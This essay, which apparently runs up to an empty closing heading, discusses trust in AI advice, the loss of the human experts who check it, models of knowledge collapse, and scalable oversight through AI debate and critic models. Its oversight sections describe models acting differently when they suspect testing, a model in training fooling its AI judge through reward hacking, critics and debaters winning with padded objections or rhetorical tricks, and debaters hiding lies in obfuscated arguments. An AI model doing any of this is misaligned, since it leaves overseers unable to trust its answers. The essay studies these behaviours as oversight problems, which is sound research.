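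Of Goldman's five tests, only track records can give a novice positive reason to trust a source without relying on another competent person, and then only if the outcome eventually becomes plain to everyone. It never becomes plain to everyone that a dental filling was needless, for example. Goldman also concedes that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that tests like his don't reliably lead novices to better-justified judgments.

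### When to defer to an AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that when an AI is more reliable than the people who consult it, they should ignore their own reasons and accept what it says. The main argument for this view is that deferring only partly to the AI lowers accuracy.

Suppose an AI answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 23 questions, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. If the doctor always follows the AI, she will be right 95 times. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right only 87 or 88 times. She will do better than the AI only if she corrects more of its mistakes than she adds of her own.

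Lange accepts much of this but rejects preemptionism. He worries that users will assume the AI has already considered everything they know. A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning for an opaque verdict also has no other basis for her diagnosis. Lange therefore wants people to weigh the AI's answer together with their own reasons. He thinks they should, by default, defer strongly to an AI that has proven reliable. But they should hold back if the question lies outside the field in which testers have validated the AI, if the AI shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if they have evidence that the AI plausibly hasn't considered.

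The last of these conditions would still be useful in a world without experts. If the woman on warfarin forgot to mention a daily herbal remedy, she knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, and she can tell the AI and ask again. She would need help applying the others. Somebody must have validated the AI on questions about drugs, and somebody must notice if it keeps making the same error. Once human experts are gone, any comparably reliable authority that disagrees will have to be another AI.

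Lange also says that deferring to an AI becomes irrational if the AI fails to accommodate "defeaters that a competent human recognises". A defeater is a reason to give up a belief or to doubt the evidence for it. For example, a pharmacologist might object that the AI based its advice on a trial that excluded patients over 75.

It is unclear what this condition requires if no competent humans are left. It might cover only the objections that competent people actually raise, in which case every AI would meet it, because nobody would raise any, and AI would become easier to trust as people became more ignorant. Or it might cover the objections that a competent person would raise if one existed. That version still distinguishes good AIs from bad ones, but nobody could tell which kind they had.

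Experts could leave behind a list of known objections for people to test later AIs against. The test would catch an AI that ignored what pharmacologists knew when they wrote the list, but it would be much less useful for a drug invented twenty years later.

Lange hopes his account will help prevent this, because experts who have to watch for defeaters will keep up their skills. But his account only describes what doctors should do, and doesn't give them the time or a reason to do it. In the example above, the doctor is wrong in 19 of her 23 disagreements with the AI. A hospital that wanted fewer errors this year might well tell her to stop contradicting it, even if her skill would be needed later.

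Lange thinks few current systems meet his requirements. Those that come close include narrow medical-imaging AIs that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that gives defenders of this view about as good a record as they could hope for. The system it tested, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

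The test was also more realistic than a written exam. A diagnostician starts with little information and has to decide what to ask, which tests to pay for and when to stop (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). When Microsoft announced results from an earlier version, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that the 21 physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The 2026 figures address the objection about textbooks, and the AI still scored more than twice as high. But the physicians still worked alone, and EconoTimes notes that the study did not include the specialist teams who might handle such cases in a hospital.

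A reader can compare the scores of 83 and 36 without knowing medicine, but they are meaningful only if the expected diagnoses, which came from doctors, were right. The cases come from clinicopathological conferences, in which a physician reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues and then learns the diagnosis that a pathologist or other specialist has established. The researchers also had to clinically validate the Judge, a component that decides whether an answer matches the recorded diagnosis. Another component, the Gatekeeper, makes up plausible results when a diagnostician orders a test that the real doctors never ran, and deciding what is plausible takes medical knowledge.

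The study compares the AI with individual generalists, using answers that medicine as a whole had already worked out. The doctors who wrote the answer key would score 100% by definition. If the AI was right and the record wrong, the benchmark would count the AI's answer as a mistake. The study is strong evidence that a patient with a baffling illness and access only to a generalist could benefit from the AI's opinion, but it cannot show that the AI is reliable where medicine has no answer.

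The answer key would also be less reliable if doctors had consulted the AI while writing it. If, in ten years, hospitals use the same system for most diagnoses and researchers test it against hospital records, it will score very well, even on cases where it misled the doctors. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients talk to the AI and researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. That design avoids the problem as long as the physicians can reach a sound diagnosis without the AI.

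### New questions and new models

The main objection to relying on a proven record is that the next question may differ from those on the test. Reliabilists have long faced a version of this difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. The process that answers the woman's question can be described as an AI answering a medical question, or as an AI answering a question about warfarin from someone who forgot to mention a herbal remedy. Each description could have a different success rate, and it isn't obvious which rate should determine whether she is justified. Microsoft's scores are for baffling illnesses and emergency cases. The AI may do much better on a routine question about painkillers, or badly when the patient leaves something out, but we can't tell from those scores.

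The AI may also behave differently outside the test, since models often suspect they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

Tests are also a slow way to establish very high reliability. If an AI answers 300 questions without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row. The questions must be a fair sample of what people ask, and somebody must know the right answer to every one. Even a perfect score on an old exam proves little if the exam may have been in the model's training data.

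The system therefore needs to be tested again when its underlying model changes. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), Microsoft's own data show that much of the system's ability comes from the underlying AI models, with the best results coming from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If Microsoft replaces them with a better model, the system will probably improve, but its 83% score will have come from the earlier version. An update that helps on average could still make it worse on rare drug interactions.

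Defenders of proven reliability can reply that testing need not stop. Lange already requires ongoing checks, and the pharmacist in Alder does this by sampling 50 answers every week. Computers can do much of this checking with little effort. Microsoft also plans to give researchers the benchmark's evaluation code, according to the Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Outsiders could then run the same kind of test on each new model and warn the public if scores fell, without needing to understand how the models work.

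Testing an updated AI on a stored set of cases could reveal that the update had damaged its knowledge of long-familiar diseases, even if the testers knew no medicine. This is a good answer to the worry about new models, but it helps less with new questions, because the old cases contain no answers about a new drug or an unfamiliar disease. Sometimes the outcome will be obvious to everyone, and a track record will build up without experts. Otherwise somebody has to work out what was wrong with the patients before anyone can score the AI's diagnosis.

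## The view that some people must still be able to check

If checking an AI's diagnosis requires someone who can make a diagnosis without it, trust in the AI stays warranted only while society keeps some people who can do that, even after the AI has become better at diagnosis than they are. The worry is that society will lose these people even while the AI works well and everyone, including the patients who follow it, acts sensibly.

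*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument of this kind about economies, cultures and states. These systems serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or going on strike, and partly because the systems have needed people in order to run. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, whatever its rulers would prefer. If it came to live on taxes from AI profits instead, that reason would weaken. This shift could happen without anyone seizing power or any AI rebelling, because firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that people easily overlook the protection that comes from being needed, because they have never seen a society without it.

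*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If the loss of human expertise held AI back, institutions might need people again. But by then, the last people able to teach a subject might have retired.

### How checkers disappear

Hospitals have rarely had to pay separately to train people who can check medical work. They hire junior doctors because there is work to do, and the juniors learn to tell good work from bad by doing it. If an AI does the work, hospitals lose their reason to hire juniors, and medicine loses its future checkers as a side effect. Marchal and colleagues make a similar argument when they apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to knowledge. They expect that new information could outgrow people's capacity to verify it, until people need AI to make sense of it at all.

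The process can start with an AI that deserves a lot of trust. Suppose Alder's AI improves until 999 of every 1,000 answers are right. The pharmacist still reads 50 answers a week, but she now finds only two or three errors a year. The town could reasonably decide to spend her salary on something else.

Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A student who expects AI to do most of a pharmacist's work in ten years may choose another subject today, so training can decline before AI can replace anyone.

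Those who do train get less practice. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They treat expertise as a stock that fades unless study and practice renew it. Their formula multiplies study by practice, so study without any practice produces no new expertise. If the formula gives the two equal weight, cutting practice by three quarters halves the flow of new expertise. Catalini and colleagues think practice on simulated cases, which AI could help produce, might fill the gap if the simulations are realistic enough.

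A more reliable AI can make skills harder to maintain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models staff who learn only when they work a case themselves that the AI gets wrong, and who lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share of cases equal to γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast they learn and γ is how fast they forget. If that share is one half and the AI then becomes a tenth as likely to fail, the share rises to 91%, because each case is much less likely to teach them anything. For radiology, the model's estimate is more than nine cases in ten, which would leave the AI little to do. The result depends on assuming that staff learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If checking a correct answer taught them just as much, the AI's reliability would not affect the share.

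As checkers lose skill, they notice fewer errors, so the AI seems more reliable than it is and people's trust no longer responds to its actual reliability. Checking then seems even more wasteful, and the town has even less reason to train anyone.

The effect may take a generation to appear. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automated systems monitored by former manual operators "are riding on their skills". Later operators would have no experience of running the process by hand. The first pharmacists to check an AI's work likewise learned their trade without one, so their success is weak evidence of how well later pharmacists will do.

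A formal requirement for human review might not stop the decline, because a pharmacist who can no longer spot a bad answer can still sign the form saying she has read it. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Ben Green examined 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people largely could not do this. He warned that such rules can create a false sense of security.

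### Why sensible people let it happen

The woman on warfarin would gain little by studying pharmacology for years to check one answer about ibuprofen. Her doctor has a similar reason to defer to the AI if it is usually right when the two disagree. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms, too, will rationally skip verification when it costs more than they themselves would lose from an error, even if other people bear much of the damage.

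A checker's work benefits people who never pay for it. Suppose 100 clinics use the same AI. A skilled checker costs £80,000 a year and saves each clinic £2,000 by finding errors. Together the clinics save £200,000, but a clinic that hired her alone would spend £80,000 to save £2,000. Each clinic is better off waiting for another to hire her, and if they all wait, nobody hires her. The clinics could agree to split the cost, but first they would have to know that she was worth it, which is hard to tell while the AI is doing well.

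Researchers who study cultural evolution call a related problem Rogers' paradox. Copying other people takes less effort than learning for oneself, but it works only while enough people keep learning directly from a changing world. As more people copy, more of what they copy is out of date, until copiers do no better than learners and the population as a whole has gained nothing from copying. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can also learn from an AI. The paradox still appears, but it goes away if people override the AI and learn for themselves after copying fails. This can help with drug advice only if somebody notices the failure.

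### How falling detection hides rising errors

People outside a field see only the errors that somebody notices. If checkers raise no false alarms, then:

noticed error rate = true error rate × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of an AI's errors that checkers notice. Suppose an AI gets 2% of its answers wrong and checkers notice 75% of the errors, so they notice errors in 1.5% of all answers. Some years later the AI gets 5% wrong, perhaps because people now ask it harder questions, and checkers notice only 30% of the errors. They still notice errors in 1.5% of all answers, so nothing seems to have changed.

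In every 10,000 answers, there were at first 200 errors, of which checkers caught 150 and missed 50. Now there are 500 errors, of which checkers catch 150 and miss 350, so unnoticed errors are seven times as common. If the detection rate fell further, from 30% to 20%, the rate of noticed errors would drop from 1.5% to 1% of answers. The AI would then appear to be improving, and people who responsibly recalibrated on this evidence would trust it more.

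This is harder to spot than the sudden update in Alder, where the pharmacist's count jumped within a week. Here errors gradually become more common while people catch a smaller share of them, so the count stays the same.

An AI that keeps improving could make up for the loss of its checkers. If its true error rate fell to 0.5% while detection fell to zero, there would be 50 unnoticed errors in every 10,000 answers, as many as at the start, so patients would be no worse off. But the rate of noticed errors would be zero, and it would also be zero if the AI were wrong 5% of the time. Anyone who wanted to rely on the AI's improvement would need another way to confirm it.

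A town could measure detection directly by slipping known errors into the sample. If the pharmacist caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the town could divide the noticed rate of 1.5% by 0.30 and recover the true rate of 5%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the AI's real ones, and somebody has to know enough to write them. Experts could write a supply in advance and store it. The "knowledge sanctuaries" that Marchal and colleagues propose could also help. These are protected collections of human-vetted knowledge that libraries, universities and cultural organizations would maintain as a reference. Without experts, though, both the stored errors and the collections would go out of date.

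### Peterson's model: losing rare knowledge

Researchers have used the term "knowledge collapse" for two different processes. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) models the loss of rare knowledge. He represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

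People in this model can correct the problem themselves. They earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so looking for neglected ideas becomes more rewarding. But they learn about these rewards only from the results of earlier rounds, and every ten rounds a new generation treats current public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know.

Peterson found that making AI samples cheaper left public knowledge further from the truth after nine generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

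The damage was much smaller under some conditions. Without new generations, the public still lost some rare knowledge, but the loss did not keep growing. People who quickly learned which source was worth more could offset a large discount. The damage also depended on how much the AI left out. In the default model, it omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, roughly two fifths of the curve. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, which leaves out about 5%, the effect was minimal. An AI that can search archives and report unusual findings may be closer to this case.

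Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, so the distances don't predict how much real societies will lose. But the change between generations matters for people's ability to check AI. A pharmacist who learned her subject from AI summaries might not notice when an AI fails to mention a rare drug interaction, because she had never heard of it.

### Acemoglu's model: losing the incentive to learn

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the incentive to learn. In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about her patient and adds a little to medical knowledge, but she benefits only from what she learns about the patient. In the basic model, the AI gives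 advice about the case and adds nothing to general knowledge. As its advice improves, the doctor gains less from working the case out herself, so she adds less to medical knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Acemoglu and colleagues describe its precision, X, with this equation:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

X rises with the community's total effort, E, and falls with Σ², the uncertainty that a changing world adds in each period. Each unit of effort adds λ to general knowledge.

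A community with a tenth as much knowledge loses only about a hundredth as much in each period, so it needs less effort to replace the loss. But people also make less effort, because studying a case is less useful to someone who knows little about disease in general. Whether knowledge recovers or vanishes depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its payoff falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, a community with a tenth of the knowledge makes about a tenth of the effort, which is more than enough to replace the loss, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, effort falls to about a thousandth, which is too little, and knowledge eventually vanishes.

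The dividing line is 4. Above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge can lose all of it, and every community does once the AI is accurate enough. Below 4, a community that starts with any general knowledge settles at a positive level, though a more accurate AI lowers that level. Even below 4, further accuracy eventually leaves people worse off, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice.

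An elasticity of 4 means that if the payoff from learning halves, people cut their effort to a sixteenth. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that Acemoglu and colleagues never measure this elasticity, although the result depends on it. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between fields. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and liability to think about, so they may keep learning even when a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that compulsory years of medical training make effort less elastic.

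In the model, everyone knows how accurate the AI's advice is and always gives it the right weight, yet general knowledge can still vanish. Warranted trust therefore doesn't guarantee that people keep the shared knowledge that makes an AI's advice useful.

Other conditions can prevent the collapse. Wider sharing of what people learn always helps, but in very large communities each tenfold increase in sharing raises the level of AI accuracy the community can withstand by only about the same fixed amount. If AI can produce knowledge that machines can verify, such as formal proofs, general knowledge never falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider deliberately making the AI less accurate. Regulators would suppress its advice until people had rebuilt general knowledge, then permanently cap its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt this is feasible because no developer wants to make its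 own product worse.

They also criticize the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, has given biologists a great deal of new knowledge to share. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so the same effort contributes more. If these contributions are large enough, a better AI could increase general knowledge.

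Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap, unlike real ones. Some people enjoy learning whether or not it is useful to them. A few enthusiasts who kept studying pharmacology could sustain some general knowledge even if everyone else stopped.

There is some evidence of the first step towards collapse. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Acemoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that AI use is already harming collective knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi reply that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and neither explanation would show that programmers had become worse at spotting bad code.

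The model also assumes that everybody can use general knowledge without first learning to understand it, so it has no separate role for checkers, who matter for warranted trust. A society could fill its databases with AI discoveries, avoid collapse as Acemoglu and colleagues define it, and still have nobody who would notice a wrong entry. The loss of checkers is therefore a separate danger that could arise even if this model proved too pessimistic.

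### Skills that people lost without harm

People have given up many skills without obvious harm. Few adults now do long division by hand, and mathematics has not suffered. Kallel and El Louadi recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make people forgetful. They think the long run of mistaken alarms since then should make us initially more skeptical of the alarm about AI. But they acknowledge that AI differs in an important way, because it can do the reasoning itself, while earlier tools mostly stored and transmitted the products of thought.

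Losing a skill is less dangerous when other people have kept it and the results are still easy to test. Hand calculation meets both conditions. Many people can still do it, and anyone who doubts a division can multiply back or try another calculator. Kulveit and colleagues add that a calculator's user still decides which calculation to do, whereas AI can increasingly make that decision too.

One of these protections may be enough. Peterson points out that hunter-gatherers could identify thousands of plants, while most people today know a few dozen. A shopper who can't tell hemlock from wild carrot is in little danger because botanists and growers can. But when the Romans' recipe for concrete was lost, nobody was left to explain why it lasted so well. Later builders could soon see whether their own concrete was strong, but they had no quick way to tell whether it would last for centuries.

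The navy's lime juice had neither protection once voyages became short. Advice on rare drug interactions could also have neither if no pharmacologists remained.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives further reasons why calculators are a poor comparison. Arithmetic is a narrow skill, and calculators are highly reliable, with errors that usually do little harm. Language models could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together, and they were not yet reliable across all these areas. Unreliability becomes a weaker objection as models improve, but the range of skills affected still matters because people also use reasoning and judgement to decide whether an answer needs checking.

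This reply to the objection also limits how much human skill a society has to preserve. Most people can forget long division, and tasks whose results anyone can test may not need human checkers. The case for keeping human checkers is strongest in fields such as pharmacology, where errors can do serious harm without leaving an obvious trace. Until now, only people have kept the skills that others lost, but a second AI might be able to keep them instead.

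## The view that AI systems can check one another

A second AI could read every answer Alder's AI gives, not just fifty a week, and probably for less than a pharmacist's salary. But this wouldn't help much if the town had to trust the second AI as blindly as Birch trusts the first. Researchers are looking for a way around this problem in their work on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the central question as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. If there is a good answer, a society could lose most of its pharmacologists and still find out when its AI is wrong about drugs.

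The main reason for hope is that finding a flaw can be far easier than producing the whole answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go. AlphaZero is an AI that plays Go at a superhuman level, so a novice can't tell whether a move it recommends is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply it finds, the first copy can answer, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the score.

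*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in programming. One AI writes a large piece of code, and another claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second disputes one step, and they end up disagreeing only about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

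### How debate works

Irving and colleagues propose training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

Suppose two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. She also loses if she drops the argument and proposes Hawaii. The judge never has to compare every possible destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the best objection available.

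Counting prime numbers shows how far a dispute can be narrowed. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. At least one of them is therefore wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge does some addition and tests that one number, instead of testing a million.

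Irving and colleagues also prove a general result. They replace the human judge with a procedure, H, that can only do fairly quick calculations. If q is the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the statements, with Alice speaking first, then Alice can win when:

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

With a single AI, the judge H could confirm only answers that come with a short proof. If two perfect players debate for long enough, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take astronomically long.

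The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyze a method called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the location of that step, its two inputs and its result. For a computation of s steps, this takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits. A billion steps would take about 33 bits, equivalent to the answers to 33 yes-or-no questions.

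These proofs assume that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never gets the last small question wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi add in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that debate requires two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they accept that only experiments can show where this is true.

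Sometimes lying is easier than exposing the lie. A dishonest Alice can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, one of which is false. Bob may know the argument has a flaw but be unable to find it, so he has nothing to show the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it arose in experiments.

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues offers a partial remedy. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice gains only if she can show that one of his estimates is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither of them can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false, and Alice can't do much better. However, Alice will also lose with some correct arguments, those whose conclusion depends on very small changes in the probabilities. The guarantee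 also concerns average rewards over many questions, so a judge could still get a particular question wrong.

This method doesn't correct for systematic errors by human judges, a problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave for future work. Such errors are likely in a field that has lost its experts. If Scott's doctors had judged a debate about scurvy, they would probably have sided with the debater who blamed the tinned meat.

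Debate is also mainly a way to train AI. Irving and colleagues note that a trained system can answer without a debate. The woman on warfarin would then see one answer, as she does now, and her trust would depend on whether the training had worked.

### Critics and easily checked answers

A simpler method is to have one AI answer, a second look for flaws, and a judge read both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes earlier work on such critic models. The models' critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics sometimes invent problems. Larger models write better critiques, but they also write answers that are harder to criticize.

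Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair as judge. They compared a debate that included a critic with a format in which the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. The critic clearly helped in three pairs, where the judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as without the critic. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

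A critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that failed, judges checked much less after the critic gave its opinion, which they treated as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition is worrying for human judges, because a person who has stopped checking the first AI may just as easily stop checking the second.

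Another approach is to train an AI to give answers that are easy to check. Elasky and colleagues describe 2024 work by Kirchner and others, who trained models to write solutions that a small verifier model could evaluate. This rewards an AI for clear reasoning, which can still lead to a false conclusion.

Chen and colleagues show mathematically how one untrusted AI could prove its work to a much weaker verifier. Suppose an AI checks a long legal contract by making thousands of small judgements, each of which a human expert could make, and the overall verdict would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. The AI first commits to all its judgements cryptographically, so it can't change them later, and proves that its verdict follows from them. The expert then checks 200 at random. If more than 1% are wrong, the chance that she misses every error is at most about 13%, and a second batch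 of 200 would reduce it to about 2%. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

An AI can also serve as the judge during training, but the system in training may learn to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't fall back. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

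That success required a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without one, the critic learned to write very long objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw.

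### Experiments with non-expert judges

In most early experiments, the judges were people or weaker models who had to answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Khan and others found in 2024 that debate helped in this setting, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), they also found that a stronger AI made judges less accurate if it was their only adviser and argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate helped less when judges could read the text themselves. These results are of limited use for fields without experts, because judges who couldn't read the text needed someone to show them the evidence, whereas a judge in such a field may have all the evidence and not know what it means.

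More recent studies come closer to that situation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after they read a debate, and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard from a single AI adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

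Debate made these judges more accurate, but they were still wrong more than two times in five. Guessing would have made them wrong half the time. Votes by small groups, weighted by confidence, were right 65.3% of the time, and people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. These rates would be too low for work such as dispensing medicine.

Replacing the people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. When Carro and colleagues didn't plant any beliefs in the models first, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

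Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway the judges of a debate. They asked 369 people to identify the culprit in short detective mysteries after reading two AIs accuse different suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its speeches, adding jargon or including a fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%).

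Liu and colleagues had told the AIs to use these tricks and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so we can't tell from the study how often this would happen in practice. More hopefully, human judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the time for the others who gave reasons. Perhaps training or a checklist could direct judges to such evidence, although the judges who cited it may have been better detectives.

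Weak judges may also find it easier to follow advisers who cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judges' results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened those of stronger judges.

Another idea is to have people review critiques of critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them. The graduates got 43.8% right alone, 68.8% when they compared two answers from an AI, and 70.3% when they also saw the AI's critiques of those answers. With one more layer of critique, their score fell to 65.6%.

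Most of this improvement came from the AI's own ability, since its original answers were right 63.3% of the time. At the first two levels, the graduates did 5 to 9 points better than the AI material they were reviewing, but at the third they did less than 2 points better. People could improve on answers they couldn't have produced, but the gain from adding more levels soon became small.

### When a second AI is an outside check

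An outside check must not depend on systems likely to share the first AI's errors. A second AI might differ from the first in its incentives, maker, training data or method, and each of these differences protects against different mistakes.

Debate relies mainly on incentives. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, and so did Kenton and colleagues. A reward for finding flaws gives a debater a reason to report an error it might otherwise have let pass, but it can't report an error it doesn't recognize. If the medical literature wrongly lists a herbal remedy as safe with warfarin, two copies of a model that learned from it will both repeat the error, and neither will object. Debate therefore protects people better against an AI that lies than against one that is mistaken.

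Using a checker from a different company helps if the error comes from one company's choices. It helps less if every company trains on much the same books, journals and web pages. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Still, some variety seems better than none. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, panels that mixed models from several companies improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

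Training AIs on different data would help most if the data came from different observations. Two AIs that had read different articles about the same flawed trial would share the trial's error. An AI that had learned from patients' blood tests could contradict one that had learned from journals, as the results of Chick's guinea pig experiments contradicted the navy's doctors.

Checking by a different method can also bring in new evidence. An AI that runs a program may catch an error that another AI missed by only reading it, and a proof checker tests each step of a formal proof by fixed rules. But a difference in design is not enough to prevent shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 83 cases that a different kind of judging model had confidently gotten wrong, and their median answer was the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

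A second AI is a useful check on the first only if it is more likely to disagree when the first is wrong than when it is right, which is Goldman's condition for a second opinion. To find out whether it meets this condition, people have to test both AIs on questions whose answers they have established without either one. A town would not know whether its second AI meets the condition just because it bought that AI from another company.

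### What people would still need to know

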